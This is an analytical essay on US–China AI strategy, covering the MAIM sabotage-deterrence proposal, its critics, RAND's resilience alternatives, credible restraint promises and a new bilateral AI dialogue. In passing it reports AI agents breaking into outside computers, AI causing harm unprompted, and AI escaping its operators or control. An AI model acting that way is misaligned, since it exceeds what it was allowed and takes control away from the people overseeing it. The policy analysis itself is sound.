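Much of the argument comes from companies that would profit if governments believed it. Tegmark observes that other industries, such as tobacco and oil, have produced inventive reasons to avoid regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the competition and preparing to sell shares, with talk of a $30 trillion market. He does not think the industry should regulate itself. Ding adds that many of the people best qualified to criticise Anthropic's views on China now work at the company or hope to, including several former officials who shaped the Biden administration's AI policy.

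Alberto notes that some readers took Amodei's September essay for a marketing ploy ahead of the share sale. Others thought it far too timid and wanted the technology stopped. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

In his November essay, Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that a careful company at the front can do more to change the industry than one that stays out of it. He says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. The 14-day wait and the delayed training run support that claim, though not very strongly. Parekh reports that the shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem to regard the measures as a sacrifice.

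An interested party can still be right, and the Commission that proposed a new Manhattan Project had no AI to sell. The conflict of interest matters most for claims that outsiders cannot check, such as how close self-improving AI is and how safely a company could handle it. Outsiders can measure the gap between released Chinese and American models, but they still depend largely on the leading labs for information about what happens inside those labs.

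## The "Superintelligence Strategy" proposal: deterrence by threat of sabotage

A state that sees a rival about to gain a lasting lead in AI has a motive to stop it by force. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published a paper called "Superintelligence Strategy". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI. The paper argues that this motive will lead great powers to threaten to sabotage one another's most dangerous AI projects, and that the threat can hold all of them back. It calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and recommends that governments make it as stable as possible.

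Hendrycks explained the timing that month in a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He said AI had begun to improve much faster at programming and other work that needs reasoning, and China had nearly caught up with the United States. He thought the plan for an American Manhattan Project, which Aschenbrenner had popularised the year before, relied on a large lead that the United States could no longer assume. He wanted officials to have another plan ready when they began to take superintelligence seriously.

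### The strategies it rejects

A hands-off strategy would place no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. Its supporters oppose compulsory testing and export controls, and they want American companies to keep publishing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Publishing them lets anyone run the system. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang discuss this position only briefly. They think it invites malicious use and is neither credible nor coherent as a security policy.

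A moratorium would halt AI development, either at once or when a model passes some danger threshold, such as the ability to hack computers. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that armed forces want these abilities, so the test result that should trigger the halt would also be a reason to continue. Governments also cannot reliably check that their rivals have stopped, and each would carry on for fear of the others' secret work. The paper concludes that states will break a moratorium unless the threat of force backs it.

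*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recalls a plan that predates MAIM: an international agreement to halt AI development. To protect the agreement, its members would be willing to bomb a "rogue datacenter" outside it. MAIM instead starts with the threat of force and leaves agreements for later.

"Superintelligence Strategy" directs most of its criticism at monopoly, in which a single project tries to secure lasting control of advanced AI. It compares the international version, a "CERN for AI" named after the European physics laboratory, to the Baruch Plan, but the idea has attracted little political interest. The national version is the Manhattan Project that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in 2024. In the paper's scenario, the government would use emergency powers to send chips to a desert compound, where the country's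 best researchers would work, many of them Chinese citizens. Satellites would see the compound and missiles could reach it. China would have little reason to wait for the project to finish, since success would leave China at America's mercy and failure might kill everyone.

A diagram in the paper shows the possible outcomes. If China attacks the project, the two countries enter an escalating conflict. If China holds off, it may still overtake the United States and build the decisive weapon itself. If the United States stays ahead but loses control of an AI that is improving itself, everyone dies. If it keeps control but the AI yields no decisive weapon, the balance of power hardly changes, but China still treats the attempt as a grave provocation. The project achieves its goal of American dominance only if the United States stays ahead, keeps control and gets the weapon.

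The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, finds the diagram too pessimistic. He argues that it takes great conviction to risk a war over a technology that does not exist yet, that states have rarely launched such attacks even when doing so made strategic sense, and that a successful strike does not always start a war. He still thinks it unwise to race in a way that spurs on a rival who had not been trying very hard.

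The original Manhattan Project faced no such danger. Germany and Japan could not reach its sites, and the Soviet Union, which knew about the project from spies, was an American ally. Hendrycks told Frazier that its secrecy would also be impossible to repeat, because a trillion-dollar datacenter would be visible to satellites and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared.

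### Why a state might expect sabotage and hold back

The argument for MAIM begins with a dilemma that is central to the summary in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. A state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it and be able to use it against rivals, or lose control of a system that may endanger every country. Rivals have reason to fear both outcomes, and better safety research would not reassure them much, because it would make the first more likely.

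A superintelligence under a rival's control would worry even a country with a large nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks gives the examples of AI that could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defence that works. Either could remove the country's ability to retaliate, which nuclear deterrence depends on. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that the general ability to invent and build new weapons faster than anyone else matters more than any single weapon. But not every dangerous ability would justify sabotage. Hendrycks thinks AI that helps people make biological weapons gives the superpowers a reason to cooperate, since terrorists would be the most likely users.

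"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes deterring, above all, what it calls an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. It distinguishes this from the AI-assisted research that companies already do. A recursion might turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, and people would have the least control over the system during the recursion.

The next step in the argument is that AI projects are easy to disrupt. The most advanced ones need enormous datacenters, which stand above ground, give off a lot of heat and have no defence against the newest missiles. Their owners' computer security is weak against a capable intelligence service, and their chips come through a fragile supply chain. A government could bury a datacenter, but "Superintelligence Strategy" estimates that construction would take three to five times as long and raise the total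 cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also interfere during construction, or threaten something else that the government values.

A state that follows this reasoning will expect its bid for superintelligence to fail, and so will not make one. In Snyder's terms this is mostly deterrence by denial, since the state would lose the project. Punishment plays a role only if rivals go on to threaten things unrelated to AI. One determined rival would be enough to deter the state, and "Superintelligence Strategy" says no treaty is necessary as long as states understand their position.

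That last condition is hard to meet because, as Mowshowitz points out, each government would have to take superintelligence seriously, believe that a rival does too, expect that rival to attack, and expect the attack to succeed or lead to total war. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Governments learned what a hydrogen bomb could do from tests in the 1950s, although nobody has used one in war. They might not see a similar demonstration of superintelligence until it was too late to sabotage the project.

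*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats mutual sabotage as one of several possible futures and gives some precedents for sabotage: Allied sabotage of the German bomb project, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These show that governments will sabotage a technology they fear. But Germany was already at war with the Allies, and neither Iran nor North Korea could threaten the United States as China could.

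### From spying to open conflict

An escalation ladder is a series of increasingly severe actions. The best-known nuclear ladder, published by the strategist Herman Kahn in 1965, had 44 rungs. The MAIM ladder in "Superintelligence Strategy" has five. The first is espionage. The second is covert sabotage, which slows or spoils a project without an open attack. The third is open cyberattacks on datacenters or their power supply, and the fourth is physical attacks on the same targets. The fifth is large-scale attacks on many datacenters and threats to assets unrelated to AI. The paper says physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

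The lower rungs give a worried government options short of war. Climbing one rung at a time may also signal to a rival that the government is increasingly alarmed and prepared to go further. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a rival confirms its intentions are hostile if it fortifies its project and refuses to negotiate after several such warnings.

Covert sabotage sends this message badly. AI training often goes wrong by itself, so the developers may never learn that anyone interfered. "Superintelligence Strategy" presents this as an advantage, since it limits the diplomatic damage. But a government that blames a failed project on its own engineers learns nothing about its rival's resolve. American troops in Europe worked as a trip wire because Moscow could see them. Hidden sabotage cannot serve as a warning about a particular act, though it can delay a project, and a general expectation of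 it may discourage investment.

### Measures to keep the standoff stable

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not expect MAIM to stay stable on its own, and they take most of their remedies from nuclear history. They want each side to know how the other would respond to a dangerous AI project, much as nuclear powers tried to map the steps that might lead to a launch. A government that knows what response to expect is less likely to mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want states to get better at cyberattacks so that they need not resort to missiles. These measures would not restrain a terrorist group or a reckless regime, so they also want to keep large stocks of chips away from both.

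"Superintelligence Strategy" also recommends that companies build large datacenters in remote places. It compares this to "city avoidance", which it describes as the superpowers' practice of putting missile silos and command posts far from big cities. Hendrycks explained the term to Frazier a little differently, as aiming nuclear weapons at the enemy's bases and sparing its cities. McNamara proposed such targeting in 1962 but soon gave it less emphasis, partly because weapons that can destroy an enemy's missiles look like preparation for a first strike. Remote datacenters raise a similar problem, because an attack that kills few people is a more believable threat but also easier for a frightened government to order.

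The next measure, modelled on the ABM Treaty, is an understanding that states will not fortify their AI projects. A state that could protect its datacenters could make a bid for dominance without fear of sabotage, just as a state with a nationwide missile shield might have attacked without fear of retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that even rumours of fortification could cause alarm. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very hard to sabotage by other means, rivals might have only missile attacks left to threaten, and the standoff might become dangerously unstable. RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes the opposite policy, which is to deter conflict by making American AI more resilient.

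MAIM also depends on security being somewhat weak. Hendrycks told Frazier that he would not advise AI companies to make themselves secure against foreign governments. He thought the attempt would take many years, make the companies less competitive and leave the superpowers less sure of what the other was doing. This conflicts directly with the strategy of Amodei, who wants much stronger protection against theft because stolen models would shorten the American lead. Hendrycks's advice is also hard to reconcile with another part of "Superintelligence Strategy", which recommends that companies guard their model weights like classified intelligence. A company might keep its weights from terrorists while remaining vulnerable to Chinese spies, but only if those spies never lose or pass on what they take.

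Inspections are the most cooperative of the measures. The threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand them, and states that can inspect a datacenter do not have to rely on spying alone to decide whether it is dangerous or only runs a public chatbot. "Superintelligence Strategy" suggests that AI systems might eventually do the inspecting. A human inspector might learn secrets and leak them, but an AI inspector would read a developer's code on the premises and report only whether the developer was keeping its commitments. The paper also mentions off-switches under joint control, which would let states stop a project together instead of sabotaging it alone.

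"Superintelligence Strategy" uses the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory, as its nuclear model for inspections. The treaty is a poor guide to how rivals behave during a race. President Eisenhower proposed the idea in 1955, but the Soviet Union refused. Governments signed the treaty only in 1992, after the Cold War had ended, and the United States and Russia have both since left it. The ABM Treaty is a better precedent, because each superpower promised not to interfere with the other's spy satellites.

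### The rest of the strategy and how the standoff should end

Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy. The second, nonproliferation, is meant for terrorists and others whom threats may not deter. Governments would treat advanced AI chips somewhat like enriched uranium, tracking where they are and preventing smuggling, and would require companies to secure their model weights and build safeguards into their models. The third part, competitiveness, leaves countries free to compete in ways that do not threaten one another's survival. "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that the United States make more chips and drones at home, set legal rules for AI agents, and soften the economic shock of automation. Hendrycks worries most about chips, because the American advantage depends on factories in Taiwan, and many forecasters thought there was at least a 20 per cent chance that China would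 invade the island this decade.

"Superintelligence Strategy" does not aim for a standoff that lasts for decades. Its conclusion describes a hoped-for future in which countries grow rich from less dangerous AI, see more to gain from trade with one another, and enter a period of détente. Several states could then supervise a slow intelligence recursion together, with little tolerance for risk and an agreement on how to share the benefits. Superintelligence would still arrive, but later and with no single owner. MAIM is therefore a way to delay superintelligence, and someone who thinks that nobody should ever build it would have to reject this outcome.

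This ending requires verification, which "Superintelligence Strategy" found lacking when it dismissed a moratorium. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments will not hurry to build inspection systems without a strong reason, and that the risk of sabotage is one. The Cold War gives this argument some support, since the superpowers began talks on limiting strategic arms in 1969, after two decades of mutual threats. By then, however, each had forces that could survive an attack, so neither risked defeat by taking its time. Under MAIM, governments would have to negotiate while their projects were exposed to sabotage and each feared that the other was about to finish first.

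### MAD and MAIM side by side

Hendrycks told Frazier that he had chosen the acronym largely as an allusion to MAD, and that there were many differences. They are considerable:

| Feature | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act to prevent | A nuclear attack | One state's bid for superintelligence |
| Trigger for a response | The attack itself | A rival's judgement that a project has become too dangerous |
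| Timing | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the response destroys | Cities, industry and armed forces | An AI project, and more if the conflict spreads |
| Main mechanism | Punishment | Denial |
| Need for attribution | The victim must know whom to strike | The target need not know who sabotaged it |
| Need for a surviving force | Essential | None, because the saboteur acts first |
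| What must stay vulnerable | Each side's population | Each side's AI projects |
| Who can take part | States whose nuclear forces can survive an attack | Any state capable of sabotage |
| Intended duration | Indefinite | Some years |

Attribution was an early subject of dispute. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that MAIM could work as MAD did. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the two critics cited unreliable retaliation and the difficulty of identifying an attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that both objections judge MAIM by the standards of a different kind of deterrence. A government that expects its project to be sabotaged has a reason to hold back even if it would never learn who did it. This is right about the decision to start a project, but after an act of sabotage the victim may still blame the wrong country, and an escalation ladder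 that both sides are supposed to understand offers little protection against that.

MAIM is also less mutual than its name suggests. Under MAD, each government holds the other's population hostage. A saboteur under MAIM needs no advanced AI of its own, so it may have nothing comparable to lose. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, says Russia may have more reason than China to attack American projects because it has no other way to compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country in this position might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' work.

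"Superintelligence Strategy" presents MAIM as an additional vulnerability that would exist alongside MAD. A country that damaged American datacenters would rely partly on its own nuclear arsenal to limit the American response, while the United States would rely on its arsenal to prevent the attack. It is hard to know which effect would be stronger.

### Whether MAIM turns MAD upside down

The RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr objected to the comparison in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), writing that "MAIM inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD." He argues that nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, since the other could still retaliate, whereas MAIM would make striking first a standing policy. He concedes that both superpowers experimented with weapons and doctrines for a first strike, but he thinks their leaders always recognised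 that a large nuclear attack would be futile.

His objection follows from the theory of crisis stability, in which secure forces let both sides wait. Under MAIM, waiting is dangerous because a rival that reaches superintelligence first might be able to block any later sabotage. A government that fears such a breakthrough therefore has a reason to attack early. The rival can foresee this, so it has a reason to hurry or to hide its work. As with Schelling's householder and burglar, each side's fear makes the other more dangerous. In an earlier critique, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

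Hendrycks and Khoja had replied to that earlier critique, among others, in September 2025, before Mazarr wrote about inversion. They call the parallel with MAD "pedagogical" and say that the case for MAIM rests on features of AI. MAD relies on retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on pre-emption, which they compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that MAD worked even though several of its assumptions did not fully hold. Their most important answer is that most of the critics' objections are to the race to superintelligence rather than to MAIM. They argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt frightened states to attack whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM, and that clear escalation ladders and inspections would make such attacks less likely.

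In this reply, Hendrycks and Khoja accept Mazarr's description of how MAIM works. They also concede more than they acknowledge, because "Superintelligence Strategy" uses MAD as more than a teaching aid. It shows MAD and MAIM side by side in a diagram that labels both stable, and it predicts a stalemate much like the one that restrained the nuclear arms race. Its argument against fortifying datacenters also comes from the ABM Treaty, whose purpose was to preserve retaliation. If MAIM does not depend on retaliation, the success of MAD is no evidence that MAIM would be stable, and supporters have to show that it would be in some other way.

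The word "pre-emption" is questionable too, because it implies that an attack is imminent. Sabotage is usually preventive if the target is a project that might produce superintelligence in a year, which its owner might then use as a weapon. The sabotage of Iran's centrifuges was also preventive. "Superintelligence Strategy" itself refers to preventive sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja justify calling it pre-emption by arguing that states would regard a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence, and that a bid for it could count as an act of war. Governments may come to accept that argument, but until they do, a state whose datacenters are sabotaged will probably consider itself the victim of aggression.

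Hendrycks comes close to a better way of connecting MAIM and MAD in his remarks about submarines and missile defence. Superintelligence might free its owner from the fear of retaliation, as the most effective missile shield would have done. On this view, MAIM protects MAD rather than copying it, because it stops either side from building the thing that would end MAD. Cold War theory then supports the prediction that rivals would be very tempted to attack before the work was finished, but it gives much less support to the hope that threatening to do so would be stable. When missile defence raised the same fear, the superpowers limited it by treaty rather than relying on a standing threat to attack each other's radars.

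### A prediction and a proposal under one name

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes MAIM as the situation states are already in, under the heading "MAIM Is the Default", and then recommends ways to maintain it. Elsewhere, the Center for AI Safety emphasises the recommendations, writing in its newsletter that the authors "propose" a deterrence regime. A sister body also announced the strategy as a "new proposal" that policymakers must put into action. Hendrycks told Frazier that he was describing where the world might be later, and was not claiming that China thought this way yet.

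In the March paper, MAIM also referred to the condition that already existed, including its dangers. By September, Hendrycks and Khoja were calling the default "unstructured preemption", in which frightened states attack one another's projects without agreed limits, and using MAIM to mean the framework that would bring this under control. The change makes the idea hard to criticise, because anyone who says that MAIM would be dangerous can be told that the danger exists anyway and that MAIM reduces it.

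"Mutual assured destruction" can reasonably name both a condition and a policy. By the late 1960s it was an observable fact that each superpower could destroy the other, whether or not anyone approved, and the ABM Treaty was a policy for keeping things that way. By contrast, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says only that a regime of threatened sabotage "may be a default". According to Mazarr, neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to expect a sudden and decisive shift in power. American officials assume the United States is ahead and will stay there, while most Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

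Delaney separates the two claims and roughly estimates the prediction's probability in the case where the United States leads and China feels threatened. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to be almost powerless if only the United States has superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works. The figures are one analyst's guesses. They also imply, though he does not point this out, a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, so MAIM would lead to a dangerous confrontation about two times for every three times it works.

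Whether MAIM is desirable is a separate question from whether it is likely, and Delaney recommends different policies depending on which outcome a person prefers. He says those who want the United States to race to superintelligence should fortify datacenters, reassure China that the United States does not mean to crush it, and threaten severe retaliation for any attack. Those who prefer MAIM should build datacenters in remote places, stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, and prepare plans for halting a rival's project. He also advises them to make China more worried about the risks of a race to superintelligence, which would hardly be necessary if MAIM were already the default.

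## Resilience and reassurance instead of threats

Under MAIM, the great powers would leave their AI projects open to attack. Several researchers, most of them at RAND, think MAIM draws the wrong lesson from the Cold War. When Wohlstetter found that American bombers were vulnerable, he wanted to protect them, and Schelling thought Americans might be safer if Soviet missiles were secure too. For AI, these researchers similarly want each country to make itself hard to cripple and to try to convince its rival that it has no plan to crush it.

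### Riding out the transition

In nuclear strategy, a force can "ride out" an attack if enough of it survives to retaliate, so its owner need not launch at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller apply the same idea to AI in their "AGI Rideout" strategy of April 2026. They argue that if officials expect the first state with AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, they will race for it, and that the race is dangerous even if the expectation is false. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger says that governments acting on guesses about the future become unpredictable and easily misread one another. Mueller defines AGI loosely, as AI at least as good as people at a fairly wide range of tasks and able to improve itself with little human help. He thinks most of the argument would also apply to other kinds of advanced AI.

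The Rideout strategy would protect the industry that develops and runs American AI, so that an attack could not easily halt its progress. It would also prepare ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, which might otherwise tempt that adversary into aggression. Like MAIM, this is largely deterrence by denial, but it is meant to convince a state that an attack will fail, whereas MAIM is meant to convince a state that its bid for superintelligence will fail.

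With Rideout, Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid a strategic disaster however AI develops, and to keep its long-term options open. They say it is not a plan to win the race or to slow it down. A government could therefore adopt it while racing or while negotiating a slowdown. But protecting American progress from disruption helps the country that is already ahead, and if the developers lost control of an AI, a protected datacenter would be harder for anyone else to stop.

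Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives a competitive reason to invest in resilience. He expects accidents to become routine as companies and governments put AI agents into systems that are already complicated, so the competition depends on how much of AI's benefit a country keeps after the damage. Suppose one country gains 100 units a year from advanced AI but loses 40 of them to accidents and misuse. A second country starts two years later with the same gains but loses only 10. Its total net gain catches up six years after the first country began, then pulls ahead. This assumes that the first country cannot use its two-year lead to hold the second one back, an assumption that supporters of racing and supporters of MAIM would both dispute.

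### Resilient Equilibrium

In February 2026, Mazarr proposed a fuller alternative to MAIM called Resilient Equilibrium. It depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, with some fields far ahead of others, and that many discoveries will need years of testing and manufacturing before they change the balance of power. He therefore expects no single moment when one state can seize control and its rival must attack or submit.

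The dangers he does expect are smaller and more frequent, such as a terrorist group with an engineered germ, an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, or a model that causes harm without anyone telling it to. Bombing a Chinese datacenter would do little against most of these. He thought the first serious incidents might come within months, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into outside computers.

The first of the strategy's four elements is restraint. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, the reverse of what MAIM recommends. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. He also wants the United States to limit its use of new AI-based powers, so that other countries do not conclude that it means to subjugate them.

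The second element is intelligence. The United States would learn as much as it could about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, and get better at identifying who was behind an attack. Mazarr thinks this will come to matter more than watching foreign armies. The third element is enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. This is a more modest goal than the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants, although the two might look much the same to Chinese officials.

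Mazarr considers the fourth element, resilience, the most important. The country would hide, disperse, harden and duplicate its AI infrastructure, and defend it against missiles and hackers. It would also prepare society as a whole, through much stronger cybersecurity, public training, and practice at running essential services when some systems have failed. RAND (2026), in *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience*, likewise wants the central goal of public policy, as AI spreads, to be the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. Mazarr's military aim is to preserve so many ways of retaliating that no attacker could expect to go unpunished.

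These elements conflict in places. Mazarr wants the United States to conceal parts of its AI infrastructure while learning everything it can about China's. If China does the same, each will know less about the other, and fear of a hidden project is one of the things that would make MAIM unstable. Missile submarines largely avoided this problem. Nobody could find them at sea, but each side could use satellites to count the other's submarines in the shipyards, so it knew roughly how many there were. Hidden datacenters would reassure rivals in the same way only if those rivals could still tell how much compute the datacenters held.

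The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a state without AI comparable to its rival's could not rely on nuclear retaliation for long, because the rival's AI would find ways to defeat its forces faster than the state could improve them. If that is right, keeping up in AI matters more than anything else in Mazarr's strategy, and small nuclear powers have little hope of doing so.

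### What makes a promise believable

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how a country could make a promise of restraint convincing. It takes a hard case, in which the United States is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way across all forms of power and keep that ability indefinitely. Patell and Guest are not sure that AI could provide such an advantage, but China might go to war for fear of it. The United States would promise not to "trample" China, meaning not to threaten its survival. They present the promise as self-interested, since the United States would give up an option it may never want in return for a lower risk of war.

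Because anyone can make a promise, a rival will look for some cost behind it. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds:

| Signal | When the state pays | Does its later conduct change the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | At once | No | The expense of mobilising troops |
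| Instalment cost | Later | No | The upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | At once | Yes, it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Property left with a third party |

Sunk and instalment costs would not reassure China here. A costly gesture is normally informative because only a sincere state will make it. But an aggressive United States would gain even more than a restrained one from putting off a Chinese attack, since it could go on to dominate China. It would therefore accept any cost that a restrained government would accept, and China would learn nothing from the gesture. To be informative, the cost has to depend on what the United States does once it has the advantage.

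A public pledge meets that condition but is probably too weak. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if their own country gains from it. Other governments can punish the United States only while it still needs them. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem.

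Their other difficulty is the type shift problem. A government may no longer want to keep its promise when the time comes, because an election has brought in new leaders or because the prospect of overwhelming power has changed the existing ones.

Patell and Guest think that several modest measures together might still help. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their AI should behave. Congress could take closer control of covert action and the use of force, but the law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill would have made presidents consult Congress about any "significant armed conflict", which it defined as combat involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. That definition might not cover an AI-enabled first strike, which could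 end within hours and involve no soldiers. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm China by suggesting that the United States was about to acquire them.

The strongest promise would be one that the United States had made itself unable to break, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The United States could build AI that lacks the most dangerous abilities, or that refuses to use them even when the US government orders it to. Nobody can guarantee either at present, and users regularly get AI systems to do things that the developers tried to prevent. China would also need to know that the United States had no secret system without the guarantee, and that ordinary AI research had not led to an invention with military uses.

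An AI that refuses to trample other countries might still help build a successor that does not. Its developers could train it to insist that every later system refuse too, but then they might be unable to correct its goals if they got them wrong.

### A promise backed by chips

Patell and Guest suggest leaving computer chips in escrow, where a third party would hold them as security for a promise. For example, the United States could promise not to trample China's interests, and put a large share of its AI chips in a country it does not control, using them over the internet. If it tried to break the promise, the host country would be allowed to seize or destroy the chips. Money would be less suitable because the host would have to repay it one day, and the United States could break its promise the day after. The chips can stay abroad indefinitely because the United States can keep using them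 while they are there.

Let *V*<sub>D</sub> be the value that an aggressive American government puts on dominating China, and *m* the value of the chips it would lose. It will keep the promise if *m* ≥ *V*<sub>D</sub>. If it valued dominance at 500, chips worth 600 would restrain it, but chips worth 100 would not. The power shift makes this condition harder to meet over time, since AI could make dominance more valuable while making the country so rich that losing the chips would hardly matter. The United States could keep adding chips, but its politicians would be reluctant to put that much compute under foreign control. It might also take the chips back by force. The host's best response would be to destroy the chips as soon as an attack on China began, so that the United States would have to strike both countries at once.

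China also has to allow for a type shift. The chips might restrain today's government, but a later one might want dominance more. Let *p* be the chance that this happens, *V*<sub>B</sub> China's loss if the United States tramples it, and *c* the cost to China of a preventive war. Waiting costs China *p* × *V*<sub>B</sub> on average, so it will hold back only if

*p* ≤ *c* / *V*<sub>B</sub>.

If China thinks being trampled would be five times as bad as a preventive war, it will wait as long as it puts the risk of being trampled at 20 per cent or less. It can therefore wait without fully trusting the United States, especially if it doubts that the United States will get a decisive advantage. If it puts the chance of that advantage at one in three, and the chance that the United States would then act aggressively at 50 per cent, the overall risk is about 17 per cent. The promise also need not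 last for ever if China expects to catch up.

This calculation assumes that a preventive attack would certainly succeed. If it had only an even chance of succeeding, attacking would remove only half the risk for the same losses, and China would tolerate a risk of up to 40 per cent before it attacked. Protecting datacenters can therefore reduce how much trust peace requires, as long as the protection does not itself convince China that the United States is planning to dominate it.

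### Whether a hardened datacenter resembles a silo or a shield

Supporters of MAIM think it would convince China of exactly that. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on AI projects remaining easy to sabotage, and it models its rule against fortifying them on the limits on missile defence. Mazarr compares protected AI to a secure second strike. Both comparisons are sound Cold War theory, but they lead to opposite policies.

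A missile in a silo normally does nothing until someone attacks its owner, but a datacenter produces something all the time. China has little to fear from being unable to attack a datacenter that is used to run businesses and find software flaws so that engineers can fix them. But if the datacenter is used to work out how to find Chinese submarines or shoot down Chinese missiles, protecting it slowly helps build a defense against China's nuclear forces.

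The right comparison therefore depends mainly on whether China's nuclear forces could survive whatever the protected AI might invent. Mazarr expects no leap sudden enough to disarm a great power, while Hendrycks and Khoja think a rival's lead in AI could become insurmountable. They disagree about deterrence partly because of this difference over technology, which studying the Cold War will not settle.

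It also matters whether China could tell what a protected datacenter was doing. A hardened building looks the same from outside whether its computers are serving customers or training a superintelligence, and Jervis thought this kind of ambiguity made the security dilemma worse. The ABM Treaty allowed each side to defend a missile field but not the whole country, and satellites could show the difference. A similar compromise for AI might let countries protect the datacenters that hospitals, banks and cyber defenders rely on, but leave the largest training sites exposed. Each side could trust this compromise only if it could check what the other's protected sites were running.

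Even purely defensive construction is dangerous while it is under way. A rival that sees the work begin knows that it can sabotage the project now but may not be able to in a few years, which is the usual motive for a preventive attack. The superpowers had less reason to worry about such an attack when they put their missiles in silos and submarines, because both did so within about a decade.

RAND's 2025 "Cyber Surprise" games give some idea of how officials might react. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, from Faster, Please!, describes six sessions in which the players, some of them former senior national-security officials, acted as the president's main security advisers. In the scenario, a Chinese AI was repairing software so quickly that American spies were losing long-held access to networks. Cyberattacks, possibly from China, then hit American factories, banks and telecommunications.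 Many players wanted to sabotage the AI or exploit their remaining access before it disappeared, and several spoke of "use-it-or-lose-it".

In the games, a government's repairs to its own software contributed to calls for an attack, although few actions are more defensive. The games do not show how much the repairs contributed, because the cyberattacks would have alarmed the players anyway, and people may take more risks in a game than in office. The games still support the fear that a sudden loss of access is dangerous when neither side knows much about the other's AI.

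Hardening datacenters is most likely to be stabilising if the United States and China both do it gradually, at about the same time, and explain what they are protecting. If the United States does it alone while promising to stay ahead, China will have more reason to see the hardening as a shield. But leaving datacenters exposed is also dangerous, because terrorists and other states could attack them as easily as China could.

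### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have begun to talk about some of this. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the statements each government published after the summit. The United States announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with an exchange of views by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. China referred to continued dialogue and joint efforts to prevent misuse, and said AI must stay under human control. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis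 communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Lonergan describes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and avoid accidental escalation. Neither limits AI or includes any means of verification or enforcement. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, did not limit weapons either, but it let their leaders ask each other what was happening. An AI channel could be useful in the same way. The players in RAND's games did not know whether the cyberattacks came from Beijing, from an AI that had escaped its operators, or from someone else, and a call to Beijing might have helped if they had believed the answer.

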